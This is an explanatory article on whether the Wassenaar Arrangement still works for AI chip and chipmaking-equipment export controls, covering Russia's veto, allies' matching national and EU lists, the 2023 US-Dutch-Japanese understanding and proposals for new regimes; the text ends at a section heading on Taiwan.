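# Is the Wassenaar Arrangement obsolete for AI chip and technology export controls?

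## What does the Wassenaar Arrangement do, and what can Russia block?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that agree on which weapons, and which civilian technologies with military uses, their governments should control for export. It was founded in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a town outside The Hague, and began work in Vienna in 1996. Its members include Russia, the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Turkey and most European Union countries, but not China.

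An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain products, software or know-how to another country. Governments base these controls on lists that define each item by its technical parameters. Wassenaar's members keep two lists. One covers arms such as tanks, missiles and military aircraft. The other covers dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and includes some kinds of chips and some of the machines that make them.

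Those entries matter because advanced AI runs on very powerful chips, which only a few companies can make, using machines that only a few other companies can build. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, set out to keep such chips and machines from China. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, published within weeks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the rules could work over time only if allies with their own chip industries cooperated. Those allies would normally agree on a common control through Wassenaar, where Russia has a vote.

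### From a proposal to a licence

A member government proposes a new control, and technical specialists then work through it in the Experts Group. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, this group deals with the lists, while a separate General Working Group deals with policy. Much of the argument is about thresholds, which entries usually have because the founders wanted to control technology that matters for modern weapons but not goods in wide civilian use. Seabed surveying equipment, for example, has been controlled only if it could work more than 300 metres down. In 2015 members raised the threshold for computers from 8 to 12.5 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed, which lifted controls on the machines in between. Members also consider whether buyers could get the same thing from a country outside the group, and whether governments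 could control it effectively.

The proposal then goes to the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually held in December. The plenary decides by consensus, so one state can stop any change to the lists. Russia can therefore block the addition of a new chipmaking machine, but it needs the agreement of the other 41 members to remove one that is already listed.

A new entry adopted in Vienna has no legal effect in a member country until that country's government writes it into law, and some governments take years to do so. In 2013, members agreed to control "intrusion software", programs that break into computers. The EU acted on this well before the United States, where BIS published its rule only in October 2021, as CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* recounts.

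Once the entry is national law, a company that wants to export the item applies to its own government, which alone decides. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, members exchange information on refusals twice a year and report refusals of the more sensitive items within 60 days. If a government approves a sale of one of these sensitive items that is essentially identical to a sale another member refused in the past three years, it should report the approval within 60 days, but it has no duty to refuse the sale. The comparable groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology are stricter because they expect members to consult before undercutting another member's refusal.

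The lists also influence export controls well beyond the member countries. György Molnár (2026), head of the Wassenaar secretariat, called them a public good open to any country in *General Debate Statement* and reported regular talks with 45 non-member partners. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are outside the group but important to the chip industry, apply similar controls.

### CoCom, and an order for an EUV machine

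Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto one another's exports, though people often say they can. The confusion probably comes from the group's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom dated from 1949 and had 17 members by the end. A member could block another's sale of a listed item to a communist country. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, and when they and their former adversaries designed its successor, they left out this veto.

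A single member can still block a revision of the lists, but members no longer have a say over one another's licences. The NTI profile is therefore misleading when it describes the difference as the absence of a veto over list revisions.

In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes them. EUV machines print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced chips depend on them. The machines were on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch export licence. The US government campaigned to stop the Netherlands from granting one, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a South China Morning Post reprint that relies here on a 2020 Reuters report.

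Because the machine was on the Wassenaar list, exporting it required a licence that the Dutch government could refuse. American officials had to persuade The Hague to do so, because neither the United States nor any other member could have used the Arrangement to stop the sale if the Dutch had approved it. If a machine is not on the list, a government needs some other legal basis to refuse its export, so it matters when a new entry is blocked.

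### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Members keep their deliberations in strict confidence, as the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes, so outsiders can't consult a voting record. The first reports were therefore cautious. In early 2023, CSIS argued only that the 2022 round had "likely" shown Russia's ability to block additional controls. CSIS was also puzzled that Russia had allowed a control on chip design software in the 2021 round. One plausible explanation is that this decision came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Western export controls that followed.

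*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter on 2025, says more firmly than earlier accounts that several additions to the control lists failed because of "a Russian veto". It also says that a growing number of states, and the EU, then adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed in Wassenaar.

Those later controls are the best public evidence of what failed in Vienna. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's control list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update combined decisions the regimes had taken in 2025 with further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The new entries include equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks (the stencils that carry a circuit pattern), machines that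 clean silicon wafers one at a time, and some advanced computing chips. Since the official account of Wassenaar's 2025 decisions mentions no chip item, these entries most likely come from the further commitments. That is an inference, and it cannot show whether Russia was the only objector to each of them.

Russia has used the same rule to keep out new members. Montenegro, a NATO country, began its application about ten years ago and believes it meets every formal condition. In a government document, it accuses Russia of obstructing admissions "for some time", according to *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a Radio Free Europe article reprinted by The Geopost. The Russian embassy did not answer the broadcaster's questions. Albania's accession is also stuck because of one member, which the European Commission does not name.

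Russia has not blocked every change, though. The chair issues a short statement on the year's results after each plenary, and every statement since 2022 lists some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), which followed the first plenary since 2019, lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated controls on high-performance computers. The update may have relaxed the computer controls, as one did in 2015, but the statement does not specify the direction.

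The closest thing to a real addition came a year later and concerned chipmaking. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) includes new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components", without saying which, and updated controls on high-performance electronic equipment. The new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) cover sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. That statement's only chip item is a clarified entry on substrates, the coated wafers on which manufacturers build chips.

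The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no chip item and, unlike the three statements before it, no new control of any kind. It lists updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer have military significance. The chairs' statements give examples rather than full lists, so this one could omit a minor chip change, but it would be strange to omit a major one.

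South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in December 2026, which was to mark the group's thirtieth anniversary. No outcome was public as of 5 December.

### Why Russia stays, and why the others cannot expel it

Russia's case for membership predates the present conflict. *Политические и экономические аспекты участия России в Вассенаарских договоренностях* (Revenko and Revenko, about 2016) discusses the politics and economics of Russian participation. It appeared in the journal of the Moscow institute that trains Russia's diplomats. One of the Revenkos had worked on the Russian side of Wassenaar for ten years, first in the founding talks and then in the group itself. The article is unofficial but unusually frank.

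The paper gives status as one reason for Russia's membership, since a permanent member of the UN Security Council should have a voice in such decisions. Another reason is self-protection. The regimes coordinate policy towards countries outside them, so a regime that includes Russia will not be turned against it. The paper reports that Russia proposed the founding text's assurance that the Arrangement targets no state or group of states. It also cites an expected commercial benefit, because a government is more likely to license a sale to a fellow member. Finally, membership lets Russia influence the control lists. Russian experts had helped to remove goods that Russia exports, and even before 2022, proposals to control items in wide civilian use had sometimes failed because the Russian delegation objected.

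The commercial argument for Russia's membership has weakened. Its proponents conceded that membership protects nobody from another member's restrictions, and recalled that the American company Silicon Graphics paid two penalties of $500,000 over four powerful computers it had supplied to a Russian nuclear centre in 1996. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments have imposed sweeping export controls on Russia. They drew these up outside Wassenaar, and Russia's membership did nothing to prevent them. The other reasons for membership still hold. If Russia left, it would give up its power over the lists and gain very little.

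The other members cannot expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explained in late 2024 that Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion, and any decision to expel a member would need the agreement of all 42 states, Russia included. An attempt could also alienate other members and leave what the paper calls a "minus several" group. That would weaken the authority of the control lists, which rests partly on the range of countries behind them, including India and Turkey.

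### What would remain difficult without Russia

The procedure would still be slow even if Russia left. CSIS estimates that adding an item to the list can take up to three years, which is a long time for AI chips. A proposal that misses one plenary normally waits a year for the next. When the pandemic led to the cancellation of all meetings in 2020, the 2019 lists stayed in force.

Any new control would also still need a military justification. The Arrangement exists to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and the technology behind them, and its members have tried to keep widely used civilian goods off the list. It is therefore easier to justify listing a submarine motor than a processor that companies buy by the thousand for ordinary data centres. The US rules of October 2022 had the wider aim of stopping or delaying the growth of an advanced chip industry in China. Wassenaar's founding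 documents do not provide for such an aim, which is also hard to reconcile with the assurance, often cited by Chinese officials, that the group targets no state.

This stems from a disagreement about China that is as old as the Arrangement. In the 1990s, when China launched Project 909 to build its own chip industry, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive chipmaking equipment while US regulators were still discussing whether to license American firms, according to CSIS. William Reinsch, then the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, testified about the problem at a Senate hearing in April 2000. In testimony quoted by The Star, he said the most advanced industrial economies in Wassenaar saw China as "an important market, not a threat", and had told Washington they would serve it. Some members even wanted China to join.

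Reinsch was talking about allies of the United States. They disagreed with Washington independently of Russia, and the Arrangement gave Washington no way to overrule them. Many of them have since grown warier of China. Members have never agreed on which countries are "states of concern", and they would have no way to enforce such an agreement.

### How US officials have judged it

The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* records that some members of Congress were dissatisfied from the start with Wassenaar's ability to coordinate controls aimed at particular countries. The October 2022 chip rules revived the complaint. Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can’t ‘Adapt’ to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told a BIS advisory committee that November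 that Wassenaar would not be able to adapt to emerging technologies, especially with Russia voting. She called for smaller groups of countries, each formed around one technology.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, said that the four existing regimes still worked in their own areas but that all of them "were built in the 90s for the world of the 90s". He proposed adding a fifth body, which might not need to run by consensus. In September 2024, without waiting for such a body, BIS issued controls on quantum computing and chipmaking items, with a licence exception for countries that adopted equivalent rules. Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said the purpose was to develop controls "alongside like-minded partners".

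Estevez and Kendler spoke for an administration that left office in January 2025, and their views do not bind the current leadership of BIS. The United States has remained a member under President Trump and joined the consensus on the 2025 list changes. SIPRI found that states increasingly acted alone or through other frameworks in 2025, but it found no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes.

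## Can members adopt the blocked controls without Russia?

Russia can block changes to the common lists, but any member government may control more at home than those lists require. By the end of 2024, more than a dozen had done so for chipmaking equipment, quantum computers or both. They took technical text that governments had already worked out together and wrote it into their own law. Officials and analysts call this "Wassenaar minus one".

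The label has also meant expelling Russia from the group. According to CSIS, that was one option American and European officials discussed at their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The group's rules do not allow expulsion, and governments instead went ahead without Russia's agreement.

### The national lists of 2024

France began on 2 February 2024 with controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. CSIS lists updates by the United Kingdom on 11 March, Canada on 19 June, Italy on 1 July, Spain on 1 August, Australia on 14 August, the United States on 6 September, Japan on 8 September and Norway on 3 October. Britain said it wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", while Japan aimed to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway pointed out that buyers will get round a control unless as many countries as possible adopt it.

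The British and American entries require a licence for every destination and name no target country. That probably made similar lists easier to adopt in Europe, where CSIS found governments wary of controls aimed explicitly at China.

### How the United States rewards matching

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of September 2024, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, controls 24 technologies. They include quantum computers, along with the cooling systems and materials they need, machines that etch silicon, EUV masks, and some 3D printers for metal parts. The rule also covers the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, a design that makes chips faster and more efficient. AI chips are not among the 24, because BIS controls them through a separate entry.

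BIS will normally approve exports of these items to close allies and refuse them to its higher-risk country groups, which include China and Russia. It decides other cases one by one. US law also requires the government to keep trying to add these technologies to the multilateral list, so the rule does not replace that effort.

A licence exception called Implemented Export Controls gives other governments a reason to match the American list. If a country adopts equivalent controls on an item, American companies can ship that item there without applying for a licence, and buyers can pass it on to other countries with equivalent controls. BIS ruled out nearly all its other licence exceptions for these items, so matching is almost the only way to avoid an application. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presented the exemption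 as a way to foster innovation among participating countries.

BIS grants the exception item by item, to countries that have matched its control on that item. *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), its table of qualifying countries, shows that in December 2024 a laboratory in Finland could buy a powerful American cooling system for quantum research under the exception. A supplier selling the same system to a laboratory in Denmark would normally have needed a licence, because Denmark had not matched that control. The supplier would probably have got one, since BIS presumes approval for allies. The exception therefore mostly saves time and paperwork, and a government has to weigh that against the burden of controlling its own companies' exports.

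BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan to its table of eligible destinations on 17 September, less than two weeks after the rule took effect (BIS, *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, 2024). By December the table included 14 partner countries. All 14 had equivalent controls on quantum computers and on the etching machines, but only five (Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) had them on EUV masks, and only those five had matched the whole list. South Korea, one of the world's main chip producers, was not in the table.

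Controls on know-how proved harder to apply within the United States. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. More than half of American degrees related to quantum science go to temporary residents, and BIS concluded that requiring licences for staff from higher-risk countries would be "devastating" to progress in the field. It instead issued a general licence for such staff and asked employers for annual reports.

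### One quantum computer, three legal texts

The lists can match closely, as they do for quantum computers. Today's qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, make frequent errors. The American entry, 4A906, therefore covers machines based on both the number of working qubits they can control and connect and the average error rate of their controlled-NOT gate, a basic operation on a pair of qubits. BIS explained that a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct or reduce them, so the entry's error-rate limit rises with the number of qubits.

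| Working qubits | Licence needed if the error rate is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

The British entry PL9014, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, and the EU's entry 4A506, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), have exactly the same steps. All three entries leave out quantum annealers, a different type of machine, and carry the same odd note that a controlled computer might not physically contain any qubits. It is very unlikely that the three were drafted independently.

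Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reported that several governments had issued identical limits and declined to discuss them on national security grounds. The article called the limits bans, but they are licence requirements. The governments may have drafted the text together, which would explain the identical wording. SIPRI's finding that states were adopting items already discussed in Wassenaar also supports this.

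Members' adoption dates differ much more than their parameters. The United Kingdom updated its list in March 2024 and the United States in September. Sweden's national controls, which also covered chips for AI, applied only from 1 November 2025, according to MAQS's *Export control update October 2025* (2025). The EU-wide entry followed two weeks later.

Members have adopted controls on AI chips less uniformly. The British list of 2024 controls a chip if it can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and has a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip works on. A chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 2 × 200 × 16, or 6,400, so it needs a licence if it also meets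 the data-exchange threshold. In 2025 the EU added its own entries for advanced computing chips and for computers containing them. The American exception does not cover AI chips, so countries that adopt matching controls on them get no benefit from it.

### Why the EU needed its own route

National lists work badly inside the EU because goods move freely between member states. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said a company could move an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. In December 2024 BIS recognised only eight of the 27 EU states as having equivalent controls on quantum computers, and three for EUV masks.

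EU law offered a partial remedy. Article 10(1) of the dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for items on another's national list. The Commission publishes these lists together to make this easier, but each government decides whether to use the power.

The Commission had set out the problem in a January 2024 White Paper. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of EU slides, summarises the Commission's concern about a "patchwork" of controls and unequal conditions for companies. The White Paper proposed adding items to the common EU list when multilateral talks were late or blocked, and creating a forum where governments could coordinate politically. In April 2025 the Commission recommended a procedure for coordinating new national lists.

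European industry largely wanted uniform rules too, but its trade associations differed over how to get them. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish groups, for the technology and defence industries, called for an EU export control regime separate from Wassenaar. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the difficulty of adding items in Vienna had led to more inconsistent unilateral decisions. DigitalEurope, the technology industry's association, supported the proposed forum and wanted expert groups on particular technologies and coordination with the United States to "avoid unilateral restrictions".

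CSIS, which collected these views in 2024, also cited the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which warned that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. Most of these complaints were about differences between countries. VDMA's position is closest to what the Commission then did. The Swedish proposal would have given up the technical work that Wassenaar already provides.

### The legal reading behind the 500 series

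On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. This unusual wording allowed the Commission to use Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation, which lets it amend the common list to reflect commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international regimes. It does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within a set period. Without that power, the EU would have had to pass new legislation or rely on national lists.

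However, Wassenaar had never adopted these items. If Article 17(1) covers only what a regime has formally agreed, Russia can in effect decide what the Commission adds by this route. The Commission stated in the memorandum to its draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025* (2025), that the power extends to commitments states have made as Wassenaar members, even if the items are not yet on the Wassenaar list. It also blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes made in 2024.

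The text gives this reading some support, since it refers to what states have accepted and does not mention consensus. A critic could reply that a promise among some members is not a commitment under the regime. Cyprus also complicates this reading because it belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar.

The institutions that could have blocked the act did not object. The Commission adopted it on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, after the two-month objection period, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). That shows political acceptance, which is unsurprising since the governments had made the commitments themselves. It does not settle the legal question, which an exporter could still try to raise in court.

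The new entries came into force on 15 November 2025. Exporters call them the "500 series" because most have a 5 as their third character, where BIS uses a 9. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, this was the first annual update to include technologies that the regimes had not agreed to control.

The chip entries in *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cover equipment for lithography, etching and depositing thin layers of material, as well as EUV masks, electron microscopes and know-how for gate-all-around transistors. One entry covers deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. A machine with a light-source wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer needs an export licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres. The Netherlands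 had already controlled some of ASML's DUV machines on its own. The EU list applies in every member state and covers used goods as well as new ones, so a chipmaker in another member state now needs a licence to sell such a machine second-hand outside the EU.

A year later the Commission updated the list again, so what began as a response to an unusual blockage is becoming a yearly routine for the EU. Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 appeared on 19 November 2026 and took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the software company AEB. Besides the EUV equipment, wafer-cleaning machines and computing chips already described, the update covers some power switches and machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in advanced chips.

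### What matching lists leave unsettled

At least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members now have equivalent controls on quantum computers through this method. They are the United States, the 26 EU states in Wassenaar, which share the same thresholds, and the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, Norway and New Zealand, whose controls BIS has recognised as equivalent. Outside the EU, fewer members control the other items, as the BIS table shows, and no government has to join.

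The gain in speed is modest. The EU acted 21 months after France, while a Wassenaar addition can take three years. National differences also remain, because EU states can still add their own items. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a further compilation of national lists in July 2026.

Governments still depend on Wassenaar for much of the technical work, because its specialists give them a shared draft. The EU's legal argument also relies on commitments made by Wassenaar members. Russia remains a member, so it can learn what the others want to control before they control it.

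The larger gap concerns licences, which each government still decides on its own. BIS starts from a presumption of refusal for China, while the EU list contains no such presumption and leaves the decision to national authorities. One government can therefore approve the sale of a type of etching machine to a Chinese customer while another refuses it under the same list entry.

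## Could a smaller group of allies replace Wassenaar for chips?

In January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment, which is the nearest thing to a test of this idea. Companies in these three countries make many of the machines that an advanced chip factory needs, and Russia had no say in the talks. The governments never published the terms, so the best evidence of them is the rules that the Netherlands and Japan later adopted.

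Both governments announced their plans in March 2023. In July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its 1949 foreign trade law. The Netherlands began requiring licences in September for equipment that included ASML's more advanced DUV machines. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 survey, explains that the Dutch relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of "public security". Neither government named China as the target.

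Kevin Wolf, a lawyer, oversaw export licensing at the US Commerce Department under President Obama. In *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), he wrote that this was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had jointly controlled exports of particular items to a particular country outside the export control regimes and without an invasion prompting them.

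He also listed what the deal left out. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, while Americans needed a licence to do so. Neither government restricted sales to named Chinese companies or supplies for China's makers of chipmaking equipment. Japan also did not plan to adopt BIS's presumption of refusal for licence applications involving China.

### Two delays

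Chinese companies used the months before the new rules to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The totals include equipment that neither country was about to control, so stockpiling may not explain the whole rise.

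Another gap, in the licensing of older immersion DUV machines, lasted a year longer. According to the 2026 Just Security article *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, the three governments had agreed to ban sales to China of the most advanced immersion DUV machines and to require licences for older models. The Netherlands did not require those licences until September 2024. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers bought the older machines, which they have used for multi-patterning, or printing one layer of a chip in several passes to get finer features than a single pass allows. The import figures for the summer of 2023 cover only the start of this period.

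Article 9 was available throughout, so Dutch law does not explain the delay. CSIS leaves open whether American diplomacy or allied reluctance was more to blame. Dutch officials were uneasy about theirs being the only EU government to act openly against China, and wanted the rest of the EU to join them. Even so, the Netherlands began requiring its own licence for the older machines within 20 months of the deal, which is quick by Wassenaar's standards.

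### How much a new body would take on

Since 2022, several American authors have proposed a new body that would be more permanent than the 2023 understanding. Their proposals differ most in how much this body would do.

Benson and Mouradian make the widest proposal in their 2023 CSIS report, *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. Their "Economic and Technology Security Regime" would coordinate allies' export controls, investment screening, supply chains and industrial strategy. They weighed five main options and conceded that the drawbacks made it hard to identify a clear best choice. Wassenaar has never dealt with investment or industrial strategy, so much of this work would be new. Governments would have more to offer one another under such a broad regime, though they could also disagree on more issues.

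In May 2022, Wolf and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a regime of "techno-democracies". It would adopt the ordinary military and non-proliferation controls that Russia blocks elsewhere, and pursue aims the existing regimes do not cover, such as countering China's drive to dominate key technologies and preventing the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses. Wolf described it as an addition to the existing regimes and "not as a replacement for the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar would keep its lists.

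The proposal does not specify which countries would found the regime or how they would vote. Members would carry out the regime's decisions through national law, so each would first have to give its export control agency the power to control exports of unlisted items and exports to named buyers and particular countries. In return, the United States would exempt member countries' exports from most of its extraterritorial controls.

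*Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, backed a similar body, again as a complement to the existing regimes. Because allies' reactions varied, it also recommended interim steps. Willing governments could coordinate extra controls through Wassenaar's Experts Group and bring their licensing policies closer together. The matching lists of 2024 came close to the first step but not the second.

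William Reinsch, the former US official who had complained about allied sales to China in 2000, prefers "mini-regimes" that each cover one technology and include only the countries that produce it. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023), he compared them with a rebuilt Wassenaar, which would keep its secretariat and control list but whose other members would have to find a way to remove Russia. A mini-regime would still need consensus, but among far fewer governments, and Wassenaar could continue to cover everything else. Reinsch acknowledged that chips are an easy case because the few other producers are all allies. Other technologies may have more producers.

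In 2026, Just Security proposed a narrow regime of this kind, called "CoCom 2.0" after the Cold War committee. Its members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. They would control chipmaking equipment first and the rest of the chip supply chain later, while Wassenaar continued alongside. Membership would be voluntary, and the article proposes no voting rule. None of the other five members has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so an informal arrangement would probably be easier to set up than a treaty body.

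The American legal basis would be the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require the State Department to coordinate chip controls with allies. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025) directs the Secretary of State to seek common controls on chipmaking equipment, its components and materials such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print chips. It also calls for joint enforcement and for reports to Congress every 90 days. The bill creates no organisation and cannot oblige an ally to join one.

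The original text of the STRIDE Act included penalties, although Just Security presents the act as the "carrots" and a companion bill, the MATCH Act, as the "sticks". If the Secretary found a country's controls insufficient, the State Department would recommend US restrictions on chip technology made there with American inputs. It would also name companies there for the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 44 votes to none in April 2026, the latest action listed in LegiList's *STRIDE Act*.

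Some evidence suggests that a regime works better without Russia. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) pointed to the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. It is the only one of the four regimes with neither Russia nor China as a member, and it was also the only one to have added substantially to its controls in recent years, including software for DNA synthesisers and the Novichok nerve agents. The Australia Group has about as many members as Wassenaar and also decides by consensus, so a new regime might not need to be very small. But its members agree that nobody should spread chemical weapons, and allies have no comparable agreement about chips.

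### What allied law allows

Wolf told the Senate in 2023 that most allies generally lacked the legal authority to impose controls outside the regimes. But CSIS's 2025 survey of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan found that all of them could add advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to their own control lists, as the Dutch and Japanese had done. They had much weaker powers over who buys an unlisted item, what the buyer does with it, and what help their citizens provide.

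| Type of control | United States | Allies in the CSIS survey |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Regime lists and its own additions, some aimed at China as a whole | Regime lists and national additions, mostly without country-wide rules |
| Named buyers | The Entity List, which includes major Chinese chip companies | No such list in the EU outside sanctions law; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
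| End use of unlisted items | Includes making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with a possible exception for the EU |
| Services by citizens | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |

The last row depends partly on interpretation. In 2022, BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments do not read their own rules that way, but some reach similar results through other laws. South Korea, for example, has repeatedly used an industrial technology law to stop companies from transferring know-how to China.

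A control that covers only listed exports is easier to get around than one that also covers goods made abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no rule covering goods made abroad. If members of a chip regime could control only listed exports from their own territory, companies could avoid those controls in the same way.

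Some of these powers are now in use. In March 2025, CSIS knew of no ally that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. The Diplomat (2025) reported that by July, Taiwan had added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list, among 601 new entries. Taiwan's economics ministry called the update "routine".

CSIS concluded that a lack of powers only partly explained why allies had fallen behind Washington. Their willingness to act and their enforcement staffing also mattered.

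### Whether allies see the same problem

In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, from December 2022, James Lewis, one of the architects of Wassenaar, argued that a successor's members would have to start from a problem they all wanted to solve. He did not think maintaining America's technological lead was such a problem, or cutting China off from the world economy, which had limited appeal in Europe and parts of Asia. He thought China's theft of intellectual property and its economic coercion would make a better case.

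Lewis favoured a small membership, limited to countries that make the technology and share political principles. He did not expect them to accept a CoCom-style veto over their exports, so he recommended a political agreement with common lists and norms. Such a regime would solve the problem of blocked changes to the control lists, but one member could still sell what another had refused, as in Wassenaar. Lewis thought governments could agree before January 2025, but no such regime had emerged by then.

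Wolf answered the sceptics by pointing to the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From March 2022, the United States and more than 30 other countries imposed similar export controls on Russia, including on ordinary commercial chips. Wolf took this as proof that allies would act together outside the regimes when the mission and the common threat were clear.

The precedent is weaker for China. Wolf himself says European governments had to fit the Russian measures into their sanctions laws because their export control laws were too narrow. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member states, so a single government could block similar measures against China. Russia had also invaded a neighbour of the EU. *The power of control*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, found that EU law would let member states adopt measures similar to the American ones, but that the EU lacked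 a firm policy on China to guide them.

Allies also have commercial reasons to hold back. An opinion article on China-US Focus argued that a new regime would probably have less support than CoCom and be less strict, because American allies trade so much with China. Wolf had heard the objection that countries gain by staying out, since their companies can win the business that American controls force US companies to give up. He had also heard fears of Chinese retaliation and objections to naming particular countries. Wolf accepted these concerns as valid but thought governments could overcome them, partly by offering members easier trade with one another. He also warned that no ally would adopt a control just to help American industry.

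By 2026, Lewis was more pessimistic. He argued in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Europeans had also become suspicious of the United States because Washington seemed to be accommodating Moscow and was hostile to NATO. He said they might still restrict technology sales to China, whose export policies threaten European industry, but could do so without the United States. He also questioned the purpose of chip controls, because China can make modern weapons with chips that are about a decade old.

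American policy has been inconsistent. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, cites reported disagreements within the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should sell China AI chips such as the H20. A Dutch or Japanese minister will find it harder to defend at home the sales their country's companies lose if Washington might let American companies sell to China.

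### Taiwan's trade bargain

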